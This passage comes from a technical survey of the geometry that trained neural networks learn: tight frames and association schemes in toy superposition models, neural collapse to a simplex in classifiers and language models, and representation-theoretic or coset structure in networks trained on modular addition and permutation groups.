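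Because this bound contains a square, a network can fill almost all of its capacity even if none of its features is close to being an eigenvector. For example, suppose that a 20-dimensional network has an 11-dimensional eigenspace and a 9-dimensional one, with eigenvalues in the ratio 9:11, and that every feature has half of its squared length in each eigenspace. The network still fills 99% of its capacity.

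One of the five known shapes, the square antiprism, behaves this way. The version with the least interference after ReLU fills 99.7% of its three dimensions, but each corner has 69% of its squared length in one eigenspace and 31% in the other. At this level of saturation, the theorem's description fits only if one treats nearby eigenvalues as equal, which requires choosing a tolerance.

### The classification theorem

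The last part of the argument concerns a single group of features that forms a tight frame. According to the theorem in the main text, the group's geometry is an instance of an association scheme if and only if the eigenspaces of its Gram matrix coincide with the strata of the scheme. Taken literally, this would exclude the pentagon, because its scheme has three strata but its Gram matrix has only two eigenspaces, since V₀ and V₂ both have eigenvalue zero. The proof in the appendix uses a weaker condition, that the Gram matrix acts on each stratum as multiplication by a single number. The theorem is true with that condition, which the pentagon satisfies.

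The proof is short. A matrix that multiplies each stratum by a number is a weighted sum of the projectors onto the strata, and the scheme's algebra consists of exactly those sums. The theorem thus gives a test for whether a given Gram matrix belongs to a given scheme, but not a way to find the scheme or a proof that training must lead to one.

Full capacity doesn't guarantee a scheme either. For example, three unit vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, together with two more at 10° and 100°, form a tight frame. They therefore fill their two dimensions exactly, and each has dimensionality 2/5, like the corners of a pentagon. But their ten pairs have eight different overlaps, which no association scheme on five points allows.

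The five vectors differ from the pentagon in the sign of their overlaps. The squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, total 7.5 for both arrangements. If we count only the positive overlaps, which ReLU doesn't remove, the total is 0.95 for the pentagon and 3.71 for the other arrangement. The dimensionality Dᵢ squares every overlap, so it doesn't reflect this difference, though the loss depends on it.

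The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix add little information. For a tight frame of n unit vectors in d dimensions, there are at most two distinct eigenvalues, zero and n/d, so n and d determine the whole spectrum. Apart from trivial cases such as perpendicular axes, the spectrum identifies the shape only when n = d + 1, and even then only up to reversing some of the vectors. For example, reversing the scissors arrow in the rock-paper-scissors triangle leaves the spectrum unchanged. Ivanov and colleagues settle the signs for the simplex by also requiring that the eigenspace for zero consist of vectors whose entries are all equal, which means that the frame vectors sum to zero.

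They acknowledge that a tight frame of any other kind isn't unique. Their example is the cube and the antiprism, which both have eight features in three dimensions, so the count "alone is not sufficient to distinguish between the different types of symmetries". To explain why networks learn the antiprism, they cite the original experiments and the Thomson problem, where the antiprism is the stable arrangement of eight charges. This is reasonable evidence, but it isn't part of the theorem. All five shapes belong to association schemes, so the scheme vocabulary describes the known results correctly, but it doesn't predict them.

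### Does training preserve the shapes?

An appendix to the same paper asks why the shapes persist once a network has found them. It studies gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, the Gram matrix G changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(GΦ + ΦG),

where Φ is the symmetrised gradient of the loss with respect to G.

Suppose renumbering the features doesn't change the loss. If some group of renumberings leaves G unchanged, it also leaves Φ unchanged. Both matrices therefore lie in the same algebra, and G stays there as training continues. If the matrices in this algebra commute, as they do in a symmetric association scheme, then Φ commutes with the projectors onto the eigenspaces of G, so the eigenspaces stay fixed and only the eigenvalues can change. Ivanov and colleagues call such a configuration a spectral fixed point.

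The argument assumes that G already lies in the algebra of a scheme, which almost never happens with random starting weights. It also doesn't cover all tight frames, although the appendix states the conclusion for tight frames in general. For example, the five vectors at 0°, 10°, 100°, 120° and 240° form a tight frame but belong to no scheme, so the proof doesn't show that they stay in place.

Moreover, a fixed point need not be stable. To prove stability, one would have to show that training undoes small disturbances. The cube satisfies every condition in the argument. If a network started with its features exactly at the corners of a cube and with equal biases, gradient flow would only change the cube's size. The same is true of the doubled tetrahedron, where pairs of features share a direction. The argument can't explain why training produces the antiprism rather than the cube. The main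 text presents stability only as a hypothesis. According to the appendix, explicit solutions of similar systems in physics remain an open problem.

### What a finite list would require

A theorem giving a finite list of shapes would have to start from the loss and establish which arrangements minimise it. If the proof relies on full capacity, it must show that the minimisers have full capacity, or bound how far they fall short. The proof must also limit the size of the blocks, since a single tight frame can contain any number of features. Within each block, it must show that only finitely many arrangements minimise the loss, up to rotation and renumbering. To be useful for measured matrices, the theorem also needs a stability estimate, so that a network with nearly the lowest loss has nearly one of the listed shapes. A separate argument would have to show that training reaches such a minimum,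 and the pentagons that never became hexagons suggest that it may not.

For two simpler problems, we know that the best arrangements fill their capacity, but this does not give a finite list of them in either case. The first is a network with unit vectors, a linear decoder and no bias, whose features are independent and have equal variance. Shi and colleagues show that its error is proportional to the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of vectors. As in the proof of the Welch bound, every tight frame minimises this sum, including the irregular ones.

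The other is the quadratic task of Scherlis and colleagues. The derivative of its expected loss with respect to Dᵢ is −2‖Wᵢ‖⁴/Dᵢ². This is never positive, so extra capacity never raises the loss, and the best network uses all of it. But a continuous family of arrangements can share the lowest loss, as the example of six features in three dimensions showed. No comparable formula is available for the ReLU autoencoder, whose loss depends on the signs of the overlaps.

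### What is known about the actual loss

For the ReLU loss itself, exact results cover only very small cases. The most complete is Tom McGrath's result for two features on a line, published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. It includes a regime in which both features point the same way, each with length about 1/√2, although they are independent. Shi and colleagues place this regime at low sparsity, when both features are important. The change from opposed to aligned features seems to be abrupt. Near such a change, far fewer starting points can lead to the best solution than to a worse one. Any two vectors on a line fill its single dimension, so full capacity does not distinguish the two solutions.

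Other calculations either compare a few chosen candidates or show that a shape is a critical point, as Chen and colleagues did for polygons. Neither kind of result rules out a better arrangement that nobody has tried.

We can see what a general theorem would have to handle by comparing two arrangements of three equally important features in a plane. One is the triangle, and the other is an opposed pair with the third feature perpendicular to it. With unit vectors and zero bias, both reconstruct any single feature exactly. As features become rarer, the choice between them therefore depends on the errors when two are active at once. Adding up the average squared errors for the three possible pairs gives:

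| Arrangement | Active features always have value 1 | Values uniform between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| triangle | 1.50 | 0.375 |
| opposed pair and a perpendicular feature | 2.00 | 0.333 |

The triangle is better if active features always have the same strength, and the opposed pair is better if their strength is uniformly distributed, as in the original toy data. The triangle is still a local minimum of these errors in the second case, so training could stop there. A theorem about the best shape would have to specify the distribution of feature strengths as well as the sparsity. For correlated features, it would also have to specify the correlations, since Prieto and colleagues obtained circles and opposed pairs from the same loss by changing only the width.

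*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) makes the analysis easier by changing the network. It keeps a single matrix W for encoding and decoding, but replaces ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and drops the bias. Cubing turns an interference of 0.1 into 0.001, so this network can also tolerate overlap. But an odd power treats positive and negative interference alike, so opposed directions lose their advantage. Results about this network's loss are therefore weak evidence about which shapes work best with ReLU.

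*The Persian Rug* (2024) keeps ReLU and the bias but uses separate matrices for encoding and decoding. It studies large networks trained until the average loss stops falling, and aims to analyse an optimal solution. It reports that the product of the two matrices, which replaces the Gram matrix, has equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries that average zero. The analysis is heuristic and describes the product statistically. The paper notes that an approximately centred equiangular tight frame and a matrix of random Gaussian entries would both fit this description.

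They also prove that ReLU can identify the active features with high probability if the directions are nearly tight, their overlaps are small and the features are sparse enough. Many irregular arrangements satisfy these conditions, so a large network can perform well without having any of the shapes in the classification.

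## Experiments with classifiers: the simplex in the last layer

For image classifiers, theory and experiment largely agree on a single shape, the regular simplex, whereas no theorem yields a short list of shapes for the toy autoencoder.

A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes. Its last layer computes a score wₖ·h + bₖ for each class, where h is the input's activation, wₖ is the class's weight vector and bₖ is its bias, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. During training, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. We can treat membership of a class as a feature whose direction is given by the class mean, the average activation of the inputs in that class.

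### Four tendencies late in training

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They continued training after the training error had all but vanished, and observed four tendencies that they named neural collapse:

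- The activations of all images in a class converge to the class mean.
- Once we subtract the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, forming a regular simplex.
- The weight vectors line up with these centred class means.
- The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

In a simplex with K corners, every pair of corners has overlap −1/(K − 1). The corners are therefore 96.4° apart for ten classes and 90.06° apart, almost perpendicular, for 1,000 classes.

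*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) points out that the average overlap is not evidence of a simplex. Centred vectors sum to zero, so their squared lengths and all their mutual inner products also add up to zero. If K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average overlap is therefore exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. Abrahao has withdrawn earlier simplex claims about language models that relied on this average.

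The spread of the overlaps around their average is more informative, but it also has to be compared with a random baseline. Ten random directions in 512 dimensions, the width of a standard ResNet18's last layer, typically have overlaps within about 0.04 of −1/9 after centring. Nearly equal angles between ten directions in a wide layer are therefore unremarkable by themselves. However, a network's class means don't start out as random directions, because similar images tend to produce similar activations. The clustering of activations within each class is also much harder to attribute to chance.

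These tendencies concern the training images. In an AIhub interview, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the discoverers report that collapse also occurs on test images, but much more slowly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding on training data but reports a "failure of test collapse" for a ResNet18 trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10.

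### Why free activations settle into a simplex

Most theories of neural collapse ignore how the network computes its activations. In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) reasoned that a sufficiently large network can give each training image almost any activation. They therefore treated the activations, or "features", as free variables and optimised them together with the weights and biases. The loss in this unconstrained-features model is the squared difference between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

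The simplex reaches zero loss, but so do many other arrangements. For example, multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves all the scores the same but can change the angles between class means. Mixon and colleagues therefore looked to the training process to explain why the simplex appears.

Suppose that each class has N images and that training starts from small activations and weights. At first, training strongly amplifies only one part of the starting values, in which each activation points along its class's weight vector and the weight vectors sum to zero. If the network starts with only this part, gradient flow changes each eigenvalue λ of the weight vectors' Gram matrix at the rate

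dλ/dt = 2λ(√N − λ).

Every positive eigenvalue therefore ends at √N. With at least K − 1 dimensions, the matrix ends with K − 1 equal eigenvalues and a zero eigenvalue for the vector whose entries are all equal, so it is the Gram matrix of a regular simplex. Mixon and colleagues proved this for networks that start with only the amplified part. For small random starts, they relied on a simulation with three classes of three images each in 15 dimensions. The smaller the starting values were, the closer the result came to the simplex.

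With cross-entropy and unit vectors, the simplex is the only optimum. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the case where a single vector xₖ serves as both the activation and the weight vector of class k. The loss for class k increases with the sum of exp(xⱼ·xₖ/τ) over the other classes j, where τ is a fixed temperature. The rest of the proof resembles Cohn and Kumar's argument for the simplex. By convexity, the sum is smallest for a given average overlap xⱼ·xₖ when all the overlaps are equal. The average overlap is lowest when the vectors are centred, and only the simplex has both properties.

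The simplex can lose this advantage in deeper models. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied free activations followed by one or more weight matrices, trained with cross-entropy and no penalty on large weights. The simplex is the best arrangement that training can approach with one matrix, but it is only a local optimum with two matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes.

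The reason is that a product of matrices of fixed overall size is larger if the matrices act on fewer dimensions. With ten classes and four weight matrices, an arrangement that uses two dimensions equally produces scores about 20 times as large overall as the simplex does. As the number of matrices grows, the best arrangement (under some symmetry assumptions) approaches a regular polygon in a plane. The angles between neighboring classes are smaller than in the simplex, but the larger scores more than make up for this in the training loss.

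Garrod and colleagues also show that in very wide networks, random starting weights push training towards the simplex early on, which may explain why the simplex is common in practice. Architecture matters too. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a result by Mondelli and co-workers that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers.

### More classes than dimensions

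*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) examines what replaces the simplex in layers with fewer than K − 1 dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues proved that if all activations and weight vectors have length 1, the best weight vectors form a softmax code in the limit of very low temperature. A softmax code makes the minimum distance from any of its points to the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them) as large as possible.

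The Tammes problem uses the distance to the nearest single point instead. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two problems have the same solutions in a plane, where the solutions are regular polygons, and when K is at most d + 1, where they are simplices. They conjecture that the solutions are always the same. This matters for neural collapse because, if no point in either problem's solutions has room to move, the best activations coincide with the weight vectors exactly when the two problems have the same solutions.

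They tested the prediction on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using a ResNet18 whose last layer they narrowed to ten dimensions. At low temperatures, the activations clustered by class and aligned with the weight vectors, and the smallest hull distance approached its optimal value. However, we can't tell from this single number what shape the 100 vectors formed.

Alcala and colleagues settled the case of d + 2 to 2d classes in d dimensions. In this range, the softmax codes are exactly Rankin's solutions of the Tammes problem, with a minimum angle of 90°, and several shapes can qualify. For example, six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron and a pair of opposite points perpendicular to it, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. Cross-entropy is lower for the tetrahedron and pair at low temperatures, and for the two triangles at high temperatures. According to their formula,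 the switch happens at a temperature of about 0.5. The general question is still open for more than 2d classes.

These shapes consist of the same perpendicular blocks as those in the toy autoencoder, although the loss is different. Interchangeable classes don't always end up in equivalent positions. The two triangles form an association scheme with two relations, but the tetrahedron and pair form a coherent configuration with two kinds of points, so two of the six classes have an exact opposite and the other four don't.

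When the overlaps differ, it also matters which class occupies which corner. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with a two-dimensional last layer on automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement is a square, and the classes can be assigned to its corners in three different ways, which the label "square" does not distinguish. In all five training runs, cats and dogs took neighbouring corners. When the researchers fixed the weight vectors in advance, test accuracy was 91.90% and 92.13% for the two assignments with cats and dogs as neighbours, and 89.95% for the one with them at opposite corners.

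### Language models as classifiers

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. In *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), Wu and Papyan list four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse: at most d + 1 classes, classes of equal size, no ambiguity about the correct label, and training well past zero error. Language modelling violates all four. For example, over half the sequences in their training data begin with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of these continue with a comma, so the correct label is ambiguous.

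One experiment used 230 small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. The models had widths of 64 to 1,024 and up to 12 layers. In larger models, activations clustered more tightly by next token, and the class means spread more evenly over the sphere. However, the overlaps between class means became more variable relative to their average, whereas they would become less variable if the means were approaching a simplex. The class means and weight vectors also didn't consistently align better in larger models.

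Even spreading is a much weaker property than a simplex. With 29,233 unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the root mean square overlap can't be smaller than 0.0307, and random directions have about 0.0313. Evenness may still be related to performance. Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one model that differed only in how the training data was shuffled. Differences in evenness accounted for 49% of the variation in validation loss, compared with 3% for differences in how equal the vectors' lengths were. This is a correlation in one small model design, with each copy trained for a single pass through the data.

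Abrahao measured 14 released models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Variance among contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the variance in activations in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. Complete collapse would make this share zero. The share showed no consistent trend with model size, so there is little sign that larger models would collapse.

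Abrahao's explanation is that two contexts with the same next token can differ in which other tokens were plausible, so a model that gave them the same activation would lose information it needs. In the binary case, Abrahao proved that the activations must vary by at least an amount proportional to this information. The measurements only partly support the explanation. The differences between the class means of related tokens tracked the estimated information, but they make up just 4–13% of the variance in most models, and total variance did not track it.

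### Unequal classes, related classes and early stopping

When some classes have more examples than others, activations often still cluster by class, but *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (2026) notes that the class means may not form a simplex or align with the weight vectors. According to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026), the lengths and directions of the class means then depend on the number of examples in each class.

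Extreme imbalance in class sizes can merge classes. For data with just two class sizes, Fang and co-workers showed in 2021 that the weight vectors of all the small classes become identical once the imbalance passes a finite threshold. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves a similar result for contrastive learning, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes other examples apart. If one class is common enough and the rest are equally rare, the best arrangement puts every rare class at the point opposite the common one, reducing the simplex to two opposite points.

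Similarities between classes also affect the shape, at least temporarily. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on an artificial language with eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. The labels were equally frequent and contained no information about which classes shared a colour or shape. Early in training, the overlaps nevertheless followed the number of attributes that two inputs shared, almost perfectly in some models. By epoch 10,000, the larger models had moved close to the simplex.

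Association schemes describe this change well. Sorting pairs of labels by the number of attributes they share fails the triangle condition, because two labels with the same colour have two common partners that share exactly one attribute with each of them, while two labels with the same shape have none. Splitting the pairs that share one attribute gives a scheme with three relations: same colour, same shape, and neither. Apart from V₀, its strata are a one-dimensional stratum for colour and two three-dimensional strata, one for shape and one for the particular combination of colour and shape. These strata have weights of 4, 2 and 0 in an ideal early arrangement, where each overlap equals the number of shared attributes, and equal weights in the simplex. Training therefore adds the missing stratum and evens out the weights, which removes the distinction between related and unrelated labels.

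Zhao and colleagues found the same sequence in two more complex artificial languages, though the late arrangements were less clean. Their networks trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas most language models train for a few epochs at most, so the timing may not apply to language models. But a network whose training stops early may still have the more informative geometry. Collapse is also gradual and, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes, starts before the training error reaches zero. A report that a network has "collapsed" should therefore state how far the collapse has gone.

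### How much the label tells us

The simplex is the association scheme with only one relation besides R₀, so its label gives the number of classes and says that every pair of them has the same overlap. If the clusters are also tight and the weights aligned, the network will assign each input to the class with the nearest mean, and no wrong class will be closer to the correct one than any other. But all fully collapsed classifiers with the same number of classes receive the same label, whatever they classify.

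The unconstrained-features model makes this limitation clear, because it contains no images. It would predict the same simplex for a network that had memorised shuffled training labels as for one that had learned to recognise cats, so calling the geometry a simplex couldn't distinguish the two networks. The degree of collapse might distinguish them, since Wu and Papyan cite a study suggesting that memorising wrong labels weakens the collapse.

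Deviations from the simplex are more informative about a particular network. If two class means coincide, the last layer no longer separates those classes. Larger overlaps within a group of classes can reveal a similarity that the labels don't encode.

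## Experiments with networks trained on group operations

In a simplex, every pair of classes is the same distance apart, so classifying a representation as a simplex gives little information about it. The inputs to a network trained on arithmetic are related in many different ways, so classifying their representation can be much more informative.

The standard task is addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The numbers form a group under this operation. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. The placement of brackets makes no difference, so (ab)c = a(bc). One member, the identity, changes nothing (here it is 0), and every member has an inverse that undoes it (here p − a undoes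 a). In these experiments the network is trained on the group operation itself. Storan and colleagues distinguish this case from symmetry that a language model learns from text.

### Overlaps that depend only on differences

The first layer of such a network stores one vector for each number, its embedding. Suppose that the overlap between the embeddings of a and b depends only on a − b, so that the Gram matrix has entries g(a − b). Each row is then the row above it, shifted by one place. Such a matrix is circulant, and waves are its eigenvectors. To see this, multiply it by the vector with entries cos(2πkb/p) and substitute d = a − b:

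Σ_b g(a − b) cos(2πkb/p) = Σ_d g(d) cos(2πk(a − d)/p) = [Σ_d g(d) cos(2πkd/p)] · cos(2πka/p)

In the last step, the sine terms cancel because g(d) = g(−d), which leaves the same wave multiplied by the number in square brackets. The calculation also works for sines and for every g, so all circulant Gram matrices share these eigenvectors. These eigenvectors span the strata of the regular p-gon's scheme, in which the relations are the distances around the cycle. For odd p, such as p = 5 for the pentagon, the strata are V₀ and (p − 1)/2 planes, one for each frequency k.

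A network can use several of these planes at once, with a different frequency k in each. If the planes are perpendicular and the network places each number a at angle 2πka/p on a circle of radius r_k in the plane for k, the weight of stratum V_k is p·r_k²/2. A full label for the embedding is therefore a list of frequencies and their weights.

### The frequencies in a trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does modular addition. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers as training data. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

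The next measurement was the share of the embedding's squared length at each of the 56 frequencies. A random embedding would have about 1.8% at each. In the trained network, only six frequencies had a non-negligible share, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For each of these frequencies, write w = 2πk/113. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The middle of the network multiplies them to obtain

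cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. One frequency would leave little margin for error. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

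A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The sixth frequency shows that a stratum can have a substantial weight in a Gram matrix even if the network barely uses it, so labels read off the matrix can be misleading.

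### Groups in which order matters

In many groups, ab and ba are different. The smallest example is S₃, the six ways to rearrange three objects: leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways), or move all three around in a cycle (two ways). Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

The natural replacement for the difference between a and b is a⁻¹b. If overlaps depend only on a⁻¹b, multiplying every element on the left by the same g leaves them unchanged. But matrices with this property may not commute, as happened with the 24 chords, and then they have no common strata. We get commuting matrices by also requiring that multiplication on the right leaves the overlaps unchanged. Since (ag)⁻¹(bg) = g⁻¹(a⁻¹b)g, the overlap must then depend only on the conjugacy class of a⁻¹b, which consists of all elements of the form g⁻¹(a⁻¹b)g. In S₃ the classes are the identity, the three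 swaps and the two 3-cycles.

Each conjugacy class C defines a relation that contains the pair (a, b) if a⁻¹b is in C. The triangle condition holds because the number of suitable third points is the number of ways to write a⁻¹b as a product xy, with x and y from given classes, and this number depends only on the class of a⁻¹b. The relations therefore form an association scheme. In groups such as S₃, where every element is in the same class as its inverse, the scheme is symmetric.

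Its strata correspond to the group's irreducible representations. A representation gives each element a matrix ρ(a) in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and it is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller ones. A d × d matrix has d² entries. Each entry, read across the whole group, is a list with one number per element, and the d² lists span a stratum. The adjacency matrix of class C acts on this stratum as |C|·χ(C)/d, where the character χ is the trace of ρ, the sum of its diagonal entries. For S₃ this gives:

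| Representation | d | Dimension of stratum | Swaps act as | Cycles act as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial (always 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| sign (−1 for swaps, otherwise 1) | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| standard (symmetries of a triangle) | 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Addition modulo p fits the same pattern. Its representations are rotations by 2πka/p. Each rotation matrix contains only two functions of a, a cosine and a sine, so the strata are planes.

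*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn the operation of any finite group in this way. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each answer c the score χ(abc⁻¹). A character is largest at the identity, so the correct answer c = ab gets the top score. The score depends only on the conjugacy class of abc⁻¹, and so only on the relation between ab and c in the scheme.

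The main test used S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Its irreducible representations have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In the network studied most closely, more than 99.9% of the variance of the input embeddings lay in the strata of two representations, sign and standard. These strata have 17 of the 120 dimensions, so random embeddings would have about 14% of their variance there. The characters of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and using them alone lowered the test loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the standard representation of the product ab from the neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing.

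This is strong evidence about which strata matter. However, belonging to the conjugacy-class scheme also requires equal weights on all 16 dimensions of the standard stratum, and the paper doesn't report testing this.

### Matrices or cosets?

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the earlier experiments on S₅ and S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm the networks learned. Its account uses subgroups, which are subsets that are groups themselves, and cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For example, the rearrangements that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup of S₅. This subgroup has five left cosets, each made up of all the rearrangements that send object 5 to a particular place.

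Suppose a neuron has to test whether ab (first b, then a) sends object 5 to place 1. The second input, b, contributes a number that depends on where b sends object 5. The first input, a, contributes a number that depends on which place a moves to place 1. Each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the values are matched so that the two contributions cancel exactly when ab passes the test. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects, so the network does not have to multiply matrices.

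Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 on S₆, Stander and colleagues found that the inputs to nearly all neurons were concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, usually with almost no variation within a coset. In 126 of the S₅ networks, deleting the neurons without this pattern had no effect on accuracy. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, without retraining, and accuracy stayed perfect while the loss fell. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this result, but the coset account explains it. In the coset account, what matters is whether a neuron's total input is zero, and ReLU makes this harder to tell because it also turns negative totals into zero.

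Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Suppose a network counts how many objects ab and c send to the same place. This count is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ fixes, which equals the character of the standard representation at abc⁻¹, plus 1. Both algorithms therefore produce the same scores, up to a constant. The embeddings don't distinguish the accounts either, because any list of numbers that depends only on where b sends object 5, and averages to zero, lies in the standard stratum.

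The accounts lead to different labels. S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. For one type of subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, Stander and colleagues found neurons that worked in the same way but were concentrated on one representation in some runs and on a different one in others. Classifying by strata would separate these networks, while classifying by cosets would group them together.

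Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, have since described another mechanism, the ρ-set circuit, and supported their analysis with compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. So far, the irreducible representations describe well where these networks store information, but the evidence that the networks actually multiply representation matrices is much weaker. Stander and colleagues looked for this multiplication in the same setting and found it only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

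### What training provably selects

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU and trains on every pair of elements of a finite group. They proved that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation ρ, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. The neuron's d × d matrix of coefficients, where d is the dimension of ρ, has rank one, so its weight for element g is proportional to the real part of v*ρ(g)u, for some fixed vectors u and v.

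The proof treats training as a climb on an energy function for each neuron. Points where the climb could stop with several representations, or with a table of higher rank, are either unstable or reachable only from exceptional starting weights, which leaves only solutions with a single representation and a rank-one table.

The theorem concerns an approximate loss that is accurate while the network's outputs are small. He and colleagues show that training on the real loss stays close to this approximation for a limited time, but the theorem describes the limit of infinite time. Their proof that the network gets every answer right covers only a class of commutative groups. For other groups they rely on experiments, including one on a non-commutative group with 21 elements.

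The theorem doesn't settle the dispute over cosets. The neuron that follows object 5 has the required form, with u picking out object 5 and v holding the five values. But the theorem allows any other u, and the approximate loss doesn't favour any direction within a representation. If ReLU networks tend to learn cosets, the reason must be something this simplified model leaves out, perhaps ReLU itself.

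For addition modulo an odd number, He and colleagues prove that the neurons in a very wide network spread evenly over all frequencies, with random phases. The Gram matrix of the embeddings then has the same weight on every stratum except V₀, so the embeddings form a regular simplex. The Gram matrix therefore doesn't show that each neuron has a single frequency, and it gets the same label as a classifier whose classes are unrelated. Something close to this may happen in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer.

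### Different runs, different representations

Nanda and colleagues trained four more transformers that differed from the first only in their random seed. All five learned the same algorithm, but with different frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

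These shapes are different even if we ignore which number each point represents. Because 113 is prime, each frequency on its own gives the same regular 113-gon, with the points visited in a different order. But the combinations differ, because some networks use more circles than others, and among the three that use four, multiplying all the numbers by a constant never turns one list of frequencies into another.

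Chughtai and colleagues found similar variation in 50 networks trained on S₅ with different seeds. Most used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used others or more than two. None used the six-dimensional representation. They concluded that networks learn circuits from a common family, but that which ones they learn is partly arbitrary.

The starting weights explain some of this. For commutative groups, He and colleagues show that if a neuron's phases are aligned from the start, the representation with the largest initial magnitude comes to dominate. In their experiments on S₄, representations of higher dimension dominated more often, because their strata have more dimensions and a random start therefore favours them. This is hard to reconcile with the missing six-dimensional representation of S₅. The S₅ networks used ReLU and weight decay, so training details probably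 matter too.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that combine a sequence of group elements. It proves that two-layer networks with vanishingly small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. To learn the task perfectly, the width of these networks must grow exponentially with the sequence length. Deeper networks can avoid this by combining neighbouring elements in stages.

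For a taxonomy, this means that we may know from the task which scheme to try, but we have to measure the strata in each network. We can also choose the wrong scheme. The numbers 1 to p − 1 form a group under multiplication modulo a prime p, and earlier work had concluded that networks trained on this multiplication needed all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an artefact of using the frequencies for addition. With p = 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If we arrange the numbers around a hexagon in this order, we can multiply them by adding their positions. The embeddings are sparse again in the frequencies that belong to this order.

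### One circle, two algorithms

Two networks can also arrange their inputs in the same shape but compute with it differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much a transformer draws on each input. In the other, the researchers held attention constant. Both transformers got every answer right and had almost perfectly circular embeddings.

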